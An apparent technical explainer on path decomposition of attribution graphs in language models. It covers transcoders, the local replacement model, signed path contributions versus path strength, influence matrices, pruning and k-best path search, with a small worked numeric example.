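# Path decomposition of attribution graphs in language models

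## What an attribution graph contains

Path decomposition is a way of explaining why a language model predicted a particular token after a particular prompt. It starts from an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model's internal parts affected one another during that prediction. Arrows run from the words of the prompt, through internal units that ideally represent recognisable concepts, to the score of the predicted token. Path decomposition splits the influence along these arrows into separate paths, then scores and ranks them. The strongest paths are a candidate explanation of the prediction.

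Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution graph for this prompt with a group of units for Texas in the middle. One route therefore runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, which looks a lot like a two-step deduction.

The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Some authors use "attribution graph" for a different object. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), the graph shows influence between prompt tokens and generated tokens and contains no internal units.

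### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers: attention, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes how each sublayer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. This means the residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far, and one can ask how much each of them contributed to the total.

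An MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, each with a QK part and an OV part. The QK part (for query and key) compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The OV part (for output and value) is a fixed linear map that determines what the head carries over from each position, in proportion to that position's weight.

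Before a sublayer takes in the residual stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

### Features in place of neurons

Neurons are hard to use as nodes in a graph of the model's computation because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, which Hanna and colleagues repeat, is that models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. Neuron activations are also seldom exactly zero, so it is hard to tell when a neuron is really active.

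A transcoder gets round this by standing in for the MLP. It takes the same input *x* and aims at the same output, but it has far more units, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what kind of input activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output when active. Training penalizes both the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's and the total activation of the transcoder's features.

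People can often tell what a feature represents. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings raise it the most were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. They also examined 50 random transcoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small research model, and found a clear pattern in 41, a possible pattern in 8 and none in 1. They judged each feature by the texts that activate it most, which they acknowledge is an imperfect proxy for what the feature does.

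This kind of transcoder is a per-layer transcoder, because its features write only to the output of the one MLP it replaces. It has a drawback that Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, describe: similar features crop up in layer after layer, so the graph fills with near-copies of the same concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for each later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over all the features up to that depth:

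ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) holds the feature activations at layer k. One feature can now replace a chain of copies, which makes the graphs shorter and simpler.

A CLT for a 16-layer model needs 136 decoder matrices, whereas per-layer transcoders need 16. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours. They think the gain is worth the extra size, though they say that per-layer transcoders, or even raw neurons, can still give useful graphs.

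### The local replacement model

The crude way to use these features is to replace the MLPs with them and run the altered model. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model. They tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The altered model's top next token matched the original's on only 50% of these prompts, so an explanation of the altered model would explain the wrong output for the other half. Reconstruction errors also compound, because an error in one layer distorts the input to the next.

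The local replacement model corrects the features' reconstruction errors for one prompt at a time. To build it, the researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The researcher then replaces the MLPs with the features and, at every layer and token position, adds a constant error term equal to the recorded MLP output minus the features' reconstruction. The attention patterns and denominators stay frozen at their recorded values, whatever changes upstream.

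All activations and logits now match the original exactly, but only because the error terms add back whatever the reconstruction missed. A transcoder with random weights would match just as exactly, with the error terms supplying nearly all of the output. Ameisen and colleagues state that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Testing whether the two models work alike requires perturbing both and comparing their responses.

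The rewriting makes the direct effects between features linear. A transformer has nonlinear steps in its MLPs, in the QK part of attention and in normalisation. In the rewritten model, features bridge the MLPs, and the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are constants, so only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain between one feature's output and a later feature's input. If one feature's activation doubles while the others stay fixed, its direct contribution to a later feature's input doubles too.

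Each feature still applies one nonlinear function to its input. In the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues, this function is JumpReLU, which returns its input unchanged if the input exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The input to JumpReLU is the feature's pre-activation. Strictly, the pre-activation, rather than the activation, depends linearly on earlier activations.

### Nodes and edges

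The attribution graph is a record of the local replacement model at work on its prompt. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One feature active at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output, at one position, that the features miss | No | Yes |
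| Logit | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

A feature active at two positions has two nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the graph does not represent what produced them, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. The circuit-tracer library creates logit nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

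An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* carries the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's pre-activation rises per unit of that activation, with everything frozen as above. In the simplest case, two features of per-layer transcoders at the same token position with no attention in between, Dunefsky and colleagues show that w is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. It measures how well what one feature writes matches what the other responds to. That number comes from the trained weights alone and only a_s depends on the prompt. (The frozen normalisation, where it applies, adds a scaling factor from the prompt as well.) Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their whole vector takes the place of the source's output.

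Because every contribution is linear, the pre-activation of a feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ A(s→t), over all sources *s* in earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions

Ameisen and colleagues write *w* in this sum, although their own definition calls for *A*. Transcoders with bias terms, such as those of Dunefsky and colleagues, also add a constant that belongs to no node. For example, suppose a feature for Texas receives 1.5 from the embedding of "Dallas", 2.0 from a feature for cities in the American South, −0.8 from a feature for European places and 0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is the sum, 3.0. If its threshold is 1.0, it is active with value 3.0, and the four edges account for that value exactly. The 2.0 might be an activation of 4.0 times a weight of 0.5.

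Edges represent only direct effects. When one feature affects another through a third, the graph shows the effect as a chain of edges. Path decomposition scores paths, which are chains of edges from an embedding to a logit.

A single edge can combine many routes. The vector that a feature writes can stay in the residual stream until the target reads it, an attention head can copy it to a later position, or several heads in different layers can process it in turn. Ameisen and colleagues expand *w* into a sum over all of these routes. Each layer on a route contributes either the identity (the vector stays where it is) or one head's attention weight times its OV map. With 8 heads per layer and ten attention layers between two features at the same position, there are 9 to the power of 10 routes, or about 3.5 billion. With a CLT, the edge also sums over every layer the source writes to. A path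 here is a chain of edges, so the routes within an edge don't count as separate paths.

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, three main paths lead to that token, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the first letter of its word. The edge from a word to its letter represents attention heads carrying information to the end of the prompt, but the graph doesn't show which heads did so or, because the attention patterns are frozen, why they attended to that word.

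The researcher computes the edges one target node at a time. A single backward pass from the node's encoder vector through the frozen model gives the weights from all possible sources. The computation required grows with the number of active features, which is on the order of a hundred per token position in these CLTs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many to read one by one.

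### Tools, and the models that researchers can trace

Dunefsky and colleagues tested their transcoders in 2024 on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic kept the core logic of that method and added cross-layer features and error nodes. They published their version on 27 March 2025, with a companion paper that applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. No public code for computing such graphs existed when Hanna and colleagues wrote theirs.

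Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced two tools that most later work relies on. One is circuit-tracer, a Python library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski that computes a graph from a prompt. The other is a graph viewer on Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research. Clicking a node in the viewer shows its strongest incoming and outgoing edges and, for a feature, the texts that activate it most. Users can pin nodes, label them, merge similar ones into a supernode, and change a feature's value to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia also accepts graphs made with other software.

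Tracing requires access to a model's internals and a set of transcoders trained on it, so public work is limited to open-weight models for which someone has trained transcoders. The first were Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, which both now have per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Hanna and colleagues then trained per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used these in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* for what they call the largest feature-circuit study on open models to date.

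McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, at all sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the 270M and 1B versions. The package page for a fork of the *circuit-tracer* library also lists a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (January 2026) that Neuronpedia could trace Gemma 3 and that circuit-tracer now worked with any model in the widely used Transformers library, once the user wrote a short mapping for it.

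Attribution graphs are also changing. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna reported in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can add attention nodes to graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with information on why attention moved from one position to another. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a cross-layer transcoder that distributes a budget of active features across layers. On 100 prompts, more of the influence in its graphs passed through features, and less through errors, than in graphs from the other designs tested.

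## How much a single path contributes

A graph with millions of edges has far more paths than edges, so researchers need a score to choose which paths to read. One score, the signed path contribution, is the amount, positive or negative, that a path adds to the logit in the local replacement model. Another, path strength, ignores signs and gives each path a share of a total that always equals 1. A graph small enough to work through by hand shows why the two scores can rank the same paths differently.

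The graph has two embeddings (e1 and e2), three features (f1, f2 and f3), one error node (r) and one logit (y). For now the features have no bias terms and all three exceed their thresholds, so each activation equals the sum of the feature's incoming edges.

| Node | Incoming edges | Activation or logit |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | +3 from e1, +1 from r | 4 |
| f2 | +4 from e2, −1 from e1 | 3 |
| f3 | +4 from f1, +3 from f2, −1 from r | 6 |
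| y | +5 from f3, +2 from f1, +1 from f2 | 8 |

Every path traced back from y ends at e1, e2 or r, because these nodes have no incoming edges. There are nine such paths.

### Signed contributions

In the path e1→f1→f3→y, the embedding e1 adds 3 units to the activation of feature f1. Feature f1 has an activation of 4 and adds 4 to f3, so each unit of f1's activation adds one unit to f3. Feature f3 has an activation of 6 and adds 5 to the logit y, so each unit of f3's activation adds 5/6 to the logit. The path therefore contributes 3 × 4/4 × 5/6 = 2.5 to the logit.

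In general, a path from a source v0 through the features v1, v2, …, vk to the logit y has the signed contribution

C = A(v0→v1) × [A(v1→v2) / a(v1)] × … × [A(vk→y) / a(vk)]

The first factor is an amount, and the others are rates. Each rate is an edge weight divided by the activation of the node the edge leaves, which recovers the per-unit weight *w*. Without the divisions, the path above would score 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, which doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

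One can also calculate a path's contribution backward from the target. Dunefsky and colleagues start with the vector that the target responds to and calculate the preceding node's attribution by taking the dot product of this vector with the node's output. They then replace the vector with one that gives the same attribution when applied to that node's *input*, and repeat the process for the node before it. They point out that the result is the same as "input-times-gradient", an attribution method that multiplies an input by the rate at which the output changes with it. Here the gradient is calculated along only one path.

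The contributions of all the paths sum to the logit. In this graph, the logit's incoming edges sum to 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. The 5 from f3 is the sum of what f3's own inputs passed through it: 4 × 5/6 = 3.33 from f1, 3 × 5/6 = 2.50 from f2 and −1 × 5/6 = −0.83 from r. We can keep splitting every term that starts at a feature in this way, without changing the total, until every term starts at an embedding or an error node. The process ends because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones. The paths from e1 then contribute 2.83, those from e2 contribute 4.67 and those from r contribute 0.50, which add up to 8.

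This property, called conservation, lets researchers check their arithmetic and interpret the signed score in units of the logit.

### Bias terms and missing amounts

Conservation requires each feature's activation to equal the sum of its incoming edge weights. The encoder and decoder biases in many transcoders break this equality because they add constants that no node represents. Treating each bias as another source with its own edges restores conservation, because the sum then includes the bias's paths.

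Leaving out biases can matter a fair amount. Suppose the +1 that f1 gets from r came from f1's encoder bias instead, and the graph had no node for that bias. That +1 adds 0.83 to the logit through f3 and 0.50 directly. The remaining paths would then sum to 6.67, and the path list would omit the other 1.33.

Published methods treat biases differently. Ameisen and colleagues define their cross-layer transcoder without biases, so its features have none to account for. Dunefsky and colleagues count learned bias vectors, along with token embeddings, among the places where a path can start. *Circuit Tracing: An in-depth explanation about creating interpretability circuits*, a blog tutorial on their method, drops an active feature's encoder bias on the assumption that the bias didn't make the feature fire. This is a reasonable shortcut for finding the main inputs, but it makes the sum approximate.

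The transcoders that Hanna and colleagues describe for circuit-tracer have encoder and decoder biases, but the paper lists only input, feature, error and logit nodes, so neither bias has its own node. The error node doesn't include the decoder bias, because the reconstruction already does. Going by these definitions, the sum of all the signed paths should differ from the logit. This remainder (the logit minus the sum) is easy to calculate and worth printing next to the path list.

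*DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, takes the opposite approach and combines all the constants into one "effective bias" for each target feature. This includes the encoder bias, the decoder biases from earlier layers and the recorded reconstruction errors, so the sum is complete. But a single constant doesn't distinguish learned biases, which are an ordinary part of the transcoder, from errors, which are failures of it.

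Cutting the graph down also loses contributions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes edges whose absolute weight is below a small cut-off, along with every path that uses them. Hanna and Ameisen compute incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, so a path traced back to any other feature stops there. These shortcuts may not change the top of the ranking, but the conservation check only works on a full graph.

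### Earlier path decompositions

Splitting a network's output into paths is older than attribution graphs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did it for transformers with attention layers and no MLPs. Hold the attention patterns fixed and ignore normalisation, and each layer turns the residual stream *x* into *x + Hx*, where *H* is the combined linear map of the layer's heads. With E for the embedding step and U for the conversion to logits, a two-layer model is

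U (1 + H2)(1 + H1) E = UE + U H1 E + U H2 E + U H2 H1 E

The path expansion multiplies out the brackets into four terms, each of which is a path. Information can go from the embedding to the logits directly, through layer 1 only, through layer 2 only, or through both layers. The number of terms doubles with every layer, and grows much faster if each head gets its own term.

Ameisen and colleagues credit this work with exploring in depth the approach of freezing attention patterns, and say it also discussed an extension to MLP layers that is essentially their own method. Paths in the path expansion pass through attention heads, whereas paths in an attribution graph pass through features. Each edge between two features in the graph includes all the routes through heads between them.

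In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) scored individual paths in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They wanted to know how the LSTM gets a verb to agree with its subject, as in "boys run" rather than "boys runs". They proposed that any natural way of splitting influence into paths should conserve influence, meaning that the influences of all the paths from an input to an output must add up to the total influence of that input on that output.

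The chain rule from calculus meets this requirement. The derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path's term is the product of the derivatives along its edges. The signed contribution has the same structure because the per-unit weight *w* in an attribution graph is a derivative in the frozen model.

But an LSTM is nonlinear, and nothing in it is frozen, so its derivatives change with the input. Lu and colleagues therefore construct a number-neutral embedding midway between a noun's singular and plural forms. They average each path's product of derivatives over inputs between the neutral embedding and the real one, then multiply by the difference between the two embeddings. Their paths sum to the change in the output when the noun goes from neutral to, say, plural, whereas the paths in an attribution graph sum to the whole logit,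 including whatever would have been there with a different noun. This makes Lu and colleagues' scores easier to connect to a specific question, but their method needs a sensible neutral version of the input, which most prompts lack.

In one study of a two-layer LSTM, the influence of the subject's number ran mainly along one path, whatever words surrounded it. A noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, such as "tree" after "boys", pushed the other way along an equivalent path of its own, without weakening the subject's path. The model could choose the wrong verb form when this push was stronger than the subject's. Measuring influence without its sign would have shown that both nouns mattered, but not that they pushed in opposite directions.

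### Path strength and the replacement score

Ameisen and colleagues do without signs in the scores that they use to simplify and evaluate graphs. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same node:

share(s→t) = |A(s→t)| / Σ |A(u→t)|, summed over all the nodes *u* with an edge into *t*

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. In the small graph, y receives absolute weights of 5 from f3, 2 from f1 and 1 from f2, so their shares are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The path e1→f1→f3→y has a strength of 3/4 × 4/8 × 5/8 ≈ 0.234.

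There is a simple way to picture this number. Imagine starting at the logit and walking backwards, choosing an incoming edge at random each time with a probability equal to its share, and stopping at a node that has no incoming edges. The strength of a path is the probability that the walk follows it. Every walk has to stop somewhere, so the strengths of all the paths add up to 1. The summed strength of all the paths from a feature to the logit, which is the feature's influence, is the probability that the walk passes through that feature. For f1 this is 0.25 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.5625. (A matrix inversion gives the influence of every node at once, without listing any paths.)

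The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at an embedding rather than an error node. It equals the share of total path strength that can be traced back to the prompt through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of end-to-end paths that proceed entirely through features, which is correct if paths are weighted by strength rather than counted equally. In the small graph, six of the nine paths (67%) start at embeddings, but they hold 0.781 of the total strength, so the replacement score is 0.781.

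These are all nine paths, in order of signed contribution:

| Path | Signed contribution | Path strength |
|---|---|---|
| e2→f2→f3→y | 3.33 | 0.188 |
| e1→f1→f3→y | 2.50 | 0.234 |
| e1→f1→y | 1.50 | 0.188 |
| e2→f2→y | 1.33 | 0.100 |
| r→f1→f3→y | 0.83 | 0.078 |
| r→f1→y | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| e1→f2→y | −0.33 | 0.025 |
| e1→f2→f3→y | −0.83 | 0.047 |
| r→f3→y | −0.83 | 0.078 |
| All paths | 8.00 | 1 |

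The signed rule ranks e2→f2→f3→y first, while the strength rule ranks e1→f1→f3→y first. The rankings differ because of f2, whose activation of 3 is the sum of 4 from e2 and −1 from e1. The signed rule divides e2's contribution by this net activation, which gives e2 a share of 4/3. The share exceeds 1 because e2's contribution also offsets e1's negative one. The strength rule divides by the sum of the contributions' absolute values, 5, which gives e2 a share of 4/5. At f1, no contribution offsets e1's, so both rules give e1 a share of 3/4.

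### What each score hides

Because strength uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a path raises or lowers the logit. The path e1→f2→f3→y lowers the logit by 0.83, yet its strength of 0.047 looks like a small contribution to the prediction. The problem is more serious for the error node. Its paths add 1.33 through f1 and subtract 0.83 through f3, for a net effect of 0.50, or about 6% of the logit, but by strength it accounts for 22%. These two percentages would give quite different impressions of how well the features explain this logit.

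The scores can rank the words differently. Summed over their paths, e2 contributes 4.67 and e1 contributes 2.83. But e1 has the higher strength, 0.494 compared with 0.288 for e2, largely because the strength rule counts e1's negative effect on f2 toward its score, as well as its positive effect on f1.

Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative, setting negative edges to zero before normalising. This stops negative edges from counting as support, but it also ignores their opposing effect. Here, the two leading paths tie at exactly 0.268, and every path with a negative edge disappears. The replacement score rises to 0.848 because the error node loses its negative edge to f3.

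Normalisation also hides missing inputs. If a feature gets most of its activation from a bias that has no node, the shares of its visible edges still add up to 1, so the path strengths look complete. With signed contributions, the researcher would notice the gap because the total would fall short of the logit.

Signed contributions have a different problem because they can cancel each other and can exceed the total. The positive paths in the table add up to 10 and the negative ones to −2, for a total of 8. As shares of that total, e2→f2→f3→y supplies 42% of the logit and the positive paths together supply 125%. The problem is worse when opposing inputs are nearly equal. Suppose a feature receives +100 from one embedding and −99 from another, so that its activation is 1, and it adds 5 to the logit. The two paths then contribute +500 and −495. They would top almost any list ranked by absolute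 size, even though together they add only 5. Under the strength rule, they split the feature's influence almost evenly and can't exceed it.

A positive sign can also be misleading, because the path may contain negative edges. If an embedding suppresses a feature that itself suppresses the logit, the path has two negative edges and a positive contribution. It supports the prediction by reducing suppression, unlike a path whose edges are all positive. Telling the two apart requires checking the sign of each edge.

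A path's strength never grows as the path gets longer, because every share is at most 1, so strength partly reflects how many steps the path has. Signed contributions can grow with length. For example, the chain f2→f3→y contributes 2.50 to the logit, but extending it back to e2 raises the contribution to 3.33. Strength is easier to search with because it cannot increase in this way.

Strength is therefore better for deciding which paths to look at, but signed contributions give the direction and size, so it makes sense to print both. An experiment is needed to tell whether removing a path would change the model's output by the stated amount.

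### Choosing the target

All of these numbers depend on the target chosen for the paths. The obvious target is the logit of the predicted token, but the token's probability depends on the differences between its logit and the others. A path can therefore add a lot to the token's logit without making the token more likely, if it raises every other logit by the same amount.

An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how this could happen. Their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. One main path starts at "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Another starts at the name and leads to basketball features, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football one. Both paths help to explain the basketball logit. If the target is instead the basketball logit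 minus the football logit, the sport path cancels to the extent that it raises both, while the name path increases the difference by raising one and lowering the other.

The small graph shows the effect on the rankings. If we add a rival token z that receives +4 from f3, +2 from f2 and nothing from f1, its logit is 6. The difference y − z is 2, and each of its incoming edges is the edge to y minus the edge to z: +1 from f3, +2 from f1 and −1 from f2.

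The target can also be a set of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence on each logit node separately and average the results, weighted by token probability. If y and z were the only candidates, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The table gives the scores of the four leading paths for each target.

| Path up to the target | Signed, y | Signed, y − z | Strength, y | Strength, y − z | Strength, weighted set |
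|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2→f2→f3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.189 |
| e1→f1→f3 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.234 | 0.094 | 0.236 |
| e1→f1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.165 |
| e2→f2 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.120 |

When the target is the difference between y and z, the path e1→f1 ranks first under both rules, although it ranked first under neither when the target was y alone. Feature f3 supports both tokens, so the paths through it lose most of their score. The score of e2→f2 changes sign because f2 supports z more than y.

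The weighted set changes much less. Since y has most of the probability, the order is close to the order for y alone, and the only change among these four paths is that e2→f2→f3 and e1→f1 no longer tie. The weighting would matter more if the probability were spread more evenly across the candidates. For z alone, the strongest path is e2→f2→z, at 0.267. A weighted set helps show what produced the plausible candidates as a group. It doesn't explain why one of them got the most probability, because a path that supports all of them keeps its full score.

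Lu and colleagues used the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one as the target for their LSTM. The subtraction removes whatever makes the verb itself likely and leaves only the choice between singular and plural. In preliminary experiments, comparing all words of the correct number with all words of the incorrect number made no meaningful difference to their results. Hanna and colleagues let users of circuit-tracer supply any function of the logits as the target, including a difference between two logits.

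The target can also be a quantity inside the model instead of an output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the usual graph construction but replaces the token logit with the score of a linear probe, which measures how strongly the residual stream at one token position points in the direction of a chosen concept. Paths in this graph show how the model came to represent the concept at that position, whether or not the model later mentions it.

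## Finding the strongest paths

The small graph with two embeddings and one logit has only nine paths, so we could score them all by hand. Scoring every path is impractical in larger graphs. Suppose a graph has ten layers of 20 nodes, with each node connected to every node in the next layer and each node in the last layer connected to a single logit. A path from the first layer to the logit includes one node per layer, so there are 20^10 paths, or about 10^13. A computer that scored a million paths per second would need about four months. Edges in an attribution graph can also skip layers, which would raise the number of paths to about 1.6 × 10^13.

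Lu and colleagues scored every path in their two-layer LSTM, around 40,000 in total. A follow-up study of BERT, an early transformer, had to use an approximation. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* that this approximation might miss the right paths.

But the ten-layer graph has only 3,620 edges, and its paths overlap heavily. A method that handles each edge once and reuses the result for every path through it avoids nearly all the work of handling each path separately.

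### Counting and summing paths

To count paths, go through the nodes from the earliest layer to the latest and give each one a number:

N(v) = 1, if v has no incoming edges

N(v) = Σ N(u), over all nodes *u* with an edge into *v*, otherwise

In the small graph, e1, e2 and r each get 1. Then f1 and f2 get 2 each, f3 gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and y gets 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. If r starts at 0 instead, y gets 6, which is the number of paths from embeddings.

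Path strengths can be summed in much the same way. Put the shares into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entry of A² for target *t* and source *s* is the sum of A(t,u) × A(u,s) over every node *u* in between, which is the total strength of all the two-edge paths from *s* to *t*. A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. Ameisen and colleagues add up all the powers to get what they call the indirect influence matrix:

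B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no cycles. If the longest path has D edges, A^(D+1) is zero, so multiplying (I − A) by (I + A + … + A^D) gives I. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of the first.

The row of B for y gives the influence of each node on the logit, which is 0.625 for f3, 0.563 for f1, 0.494 for e1, 0.359 for f2, 0.288 for e2 and 0.219 for r. We can compute this row without the inverse by giving y a value of 1 and working backwards, passing each node's value to its sources in proportion to their shares. The full matrix gives the influence between every pair of nodes.

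The individual powers of A also separate the total strength by path length. Ameisen and colleagues used them to compare graphs of the same prompt, and found that the average path had 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

To measure the influence of a group of features, we can delete their nodes, leave the other shares as they were, and see how much strength still runs from the embeddings to the logit. Deleting f1 and f3 leaves 0.125 of the original 0.781, so the pair carries the other 0.656. Adding up the members' influences would count a path twice if it passes through two of them. For f1 and f3, the sum would be 1.19, which is more than the whole.

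Hanna and Ameisen measured flow through a group of features in the Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". When the models correctly chose "an", a larger share of the flow from inputs to logits went through features for the upcoming noun than when they got it wrong, though the share was never large. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the flow goes through features that promote both articles.

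### Pruning by influence

Influence scores also tell researchers which parts of a graph they can leave out. The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues removes nodes first and then edges:

1. Compute the matrix of shares, A.
2. Compute B from A.
3. Average the rows of B that belong to logit nodes, weighting each by its token's probability. This gives every node one influence score.
4. Sort the nodes by score and keep them from the top down until they account for about 80% of the sum of all the scores.
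5. Recompute A and the influence scores on the smaller graph. Set each logit node's score to its token's probability.
6. Score each edge as its share multiplied by the score of its target. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total.

The published pseudocode multiplies B by the vector of logit weights, but the weights have to multiply B from the left because the rows of B are targets. Multiplying from the right gives zero for every node. Logit nodes also need an exemption from step 4, since they have no outgoing edges and therefore no influence.

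In the full graph, an edge's score is the total strength of the complete paths that include it. The node scores overlap more, because a path adds its strength to the score of every node on it before the logit. In the small graph, the node scores sum to 2.55, so keeping 80% of node influence does not mean keeping 80% of path strength.

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to balance keeping important paths against readability. The defaults typically leave about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. An example in the circuit-tracer paper by Hanna and colleagues uses thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges.

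For long prompts, even building the full graph takes a lot of computation, so Ameisen and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that builds only the influential part. It starts from the logits and computes their incoming edges. It then estimates the influence of every node found so far, picks the *k* most influential nodes whose incoming edges are still unknown, computes those edges, and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes. In the meantime, it treats unexplored nodes as errors because it can't trace anything back through them.

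The estimates in this version can be too low but never too high. An explored node has all its incoming edges, so its shares are exact, and the estimates leave out only the paths that run through unexplored nodes. A node's estimate can therefore rise as the search continues but never fall. If a node reaches the logit mainly through many weak intermediaries, the search may never explore them, and the node's estimate will stay too low.

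### Two exact searches

Influence scores don't identify the strongest path, because a node can score highly when either one strong path or many weak ones run through it.

A greedy search is the simplest way to look for individual paths. Dunefsky and colleagues used one in 2024, and *Circuit Tracing: An in-depth explanation about creating interpretability circuits* explains how it works. The search starts at the target, scores every contributor to the current node, keeps the top few, and repeats from those. A later stage merges the paths into one graph so that shared nodes aren't counted twice.

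Greedy search is fast, but it can miss the best path. Suppose we keep only one contributor at each step and rank by signed contribution. We go from y to f3, which adds 5, and then to f1, because f1 contributes 3.33 to that 5 and f2 only 2.50. The search ends at e1 with a path worth 2.50. The path with the largest signed contribution is e2→f2→f3→y, worth 3.33, but the search missed it because it chose f1 over f2.

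A k-best search fixes this by storing at every node a list of the *k* strongest partial paths that reach it from any embedding. We process the nodes from early layers to late ones. At each node, we extend every path in its sources' lists by one edge, multiply the path's strength by that edge's share, merge the results, and keep the top *k*. The list at the logit then contains the *k* strongest paths from the embeddings to the logit.

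With *k* = 2, the list at f1 has one entry, 0.75 from e1. The list at f2 has two, 0.8 from e2 and 0.2 from e1. Three partial paths reach f3, with strengths of 0.375, 0.3 and 0.075, and we drop the weakest. At y, the strongest path is e1→f1→f3→y at 0.234. Two others tie for second at 0.1875, and since *k* = 2, we keep one of them arbitrarily.

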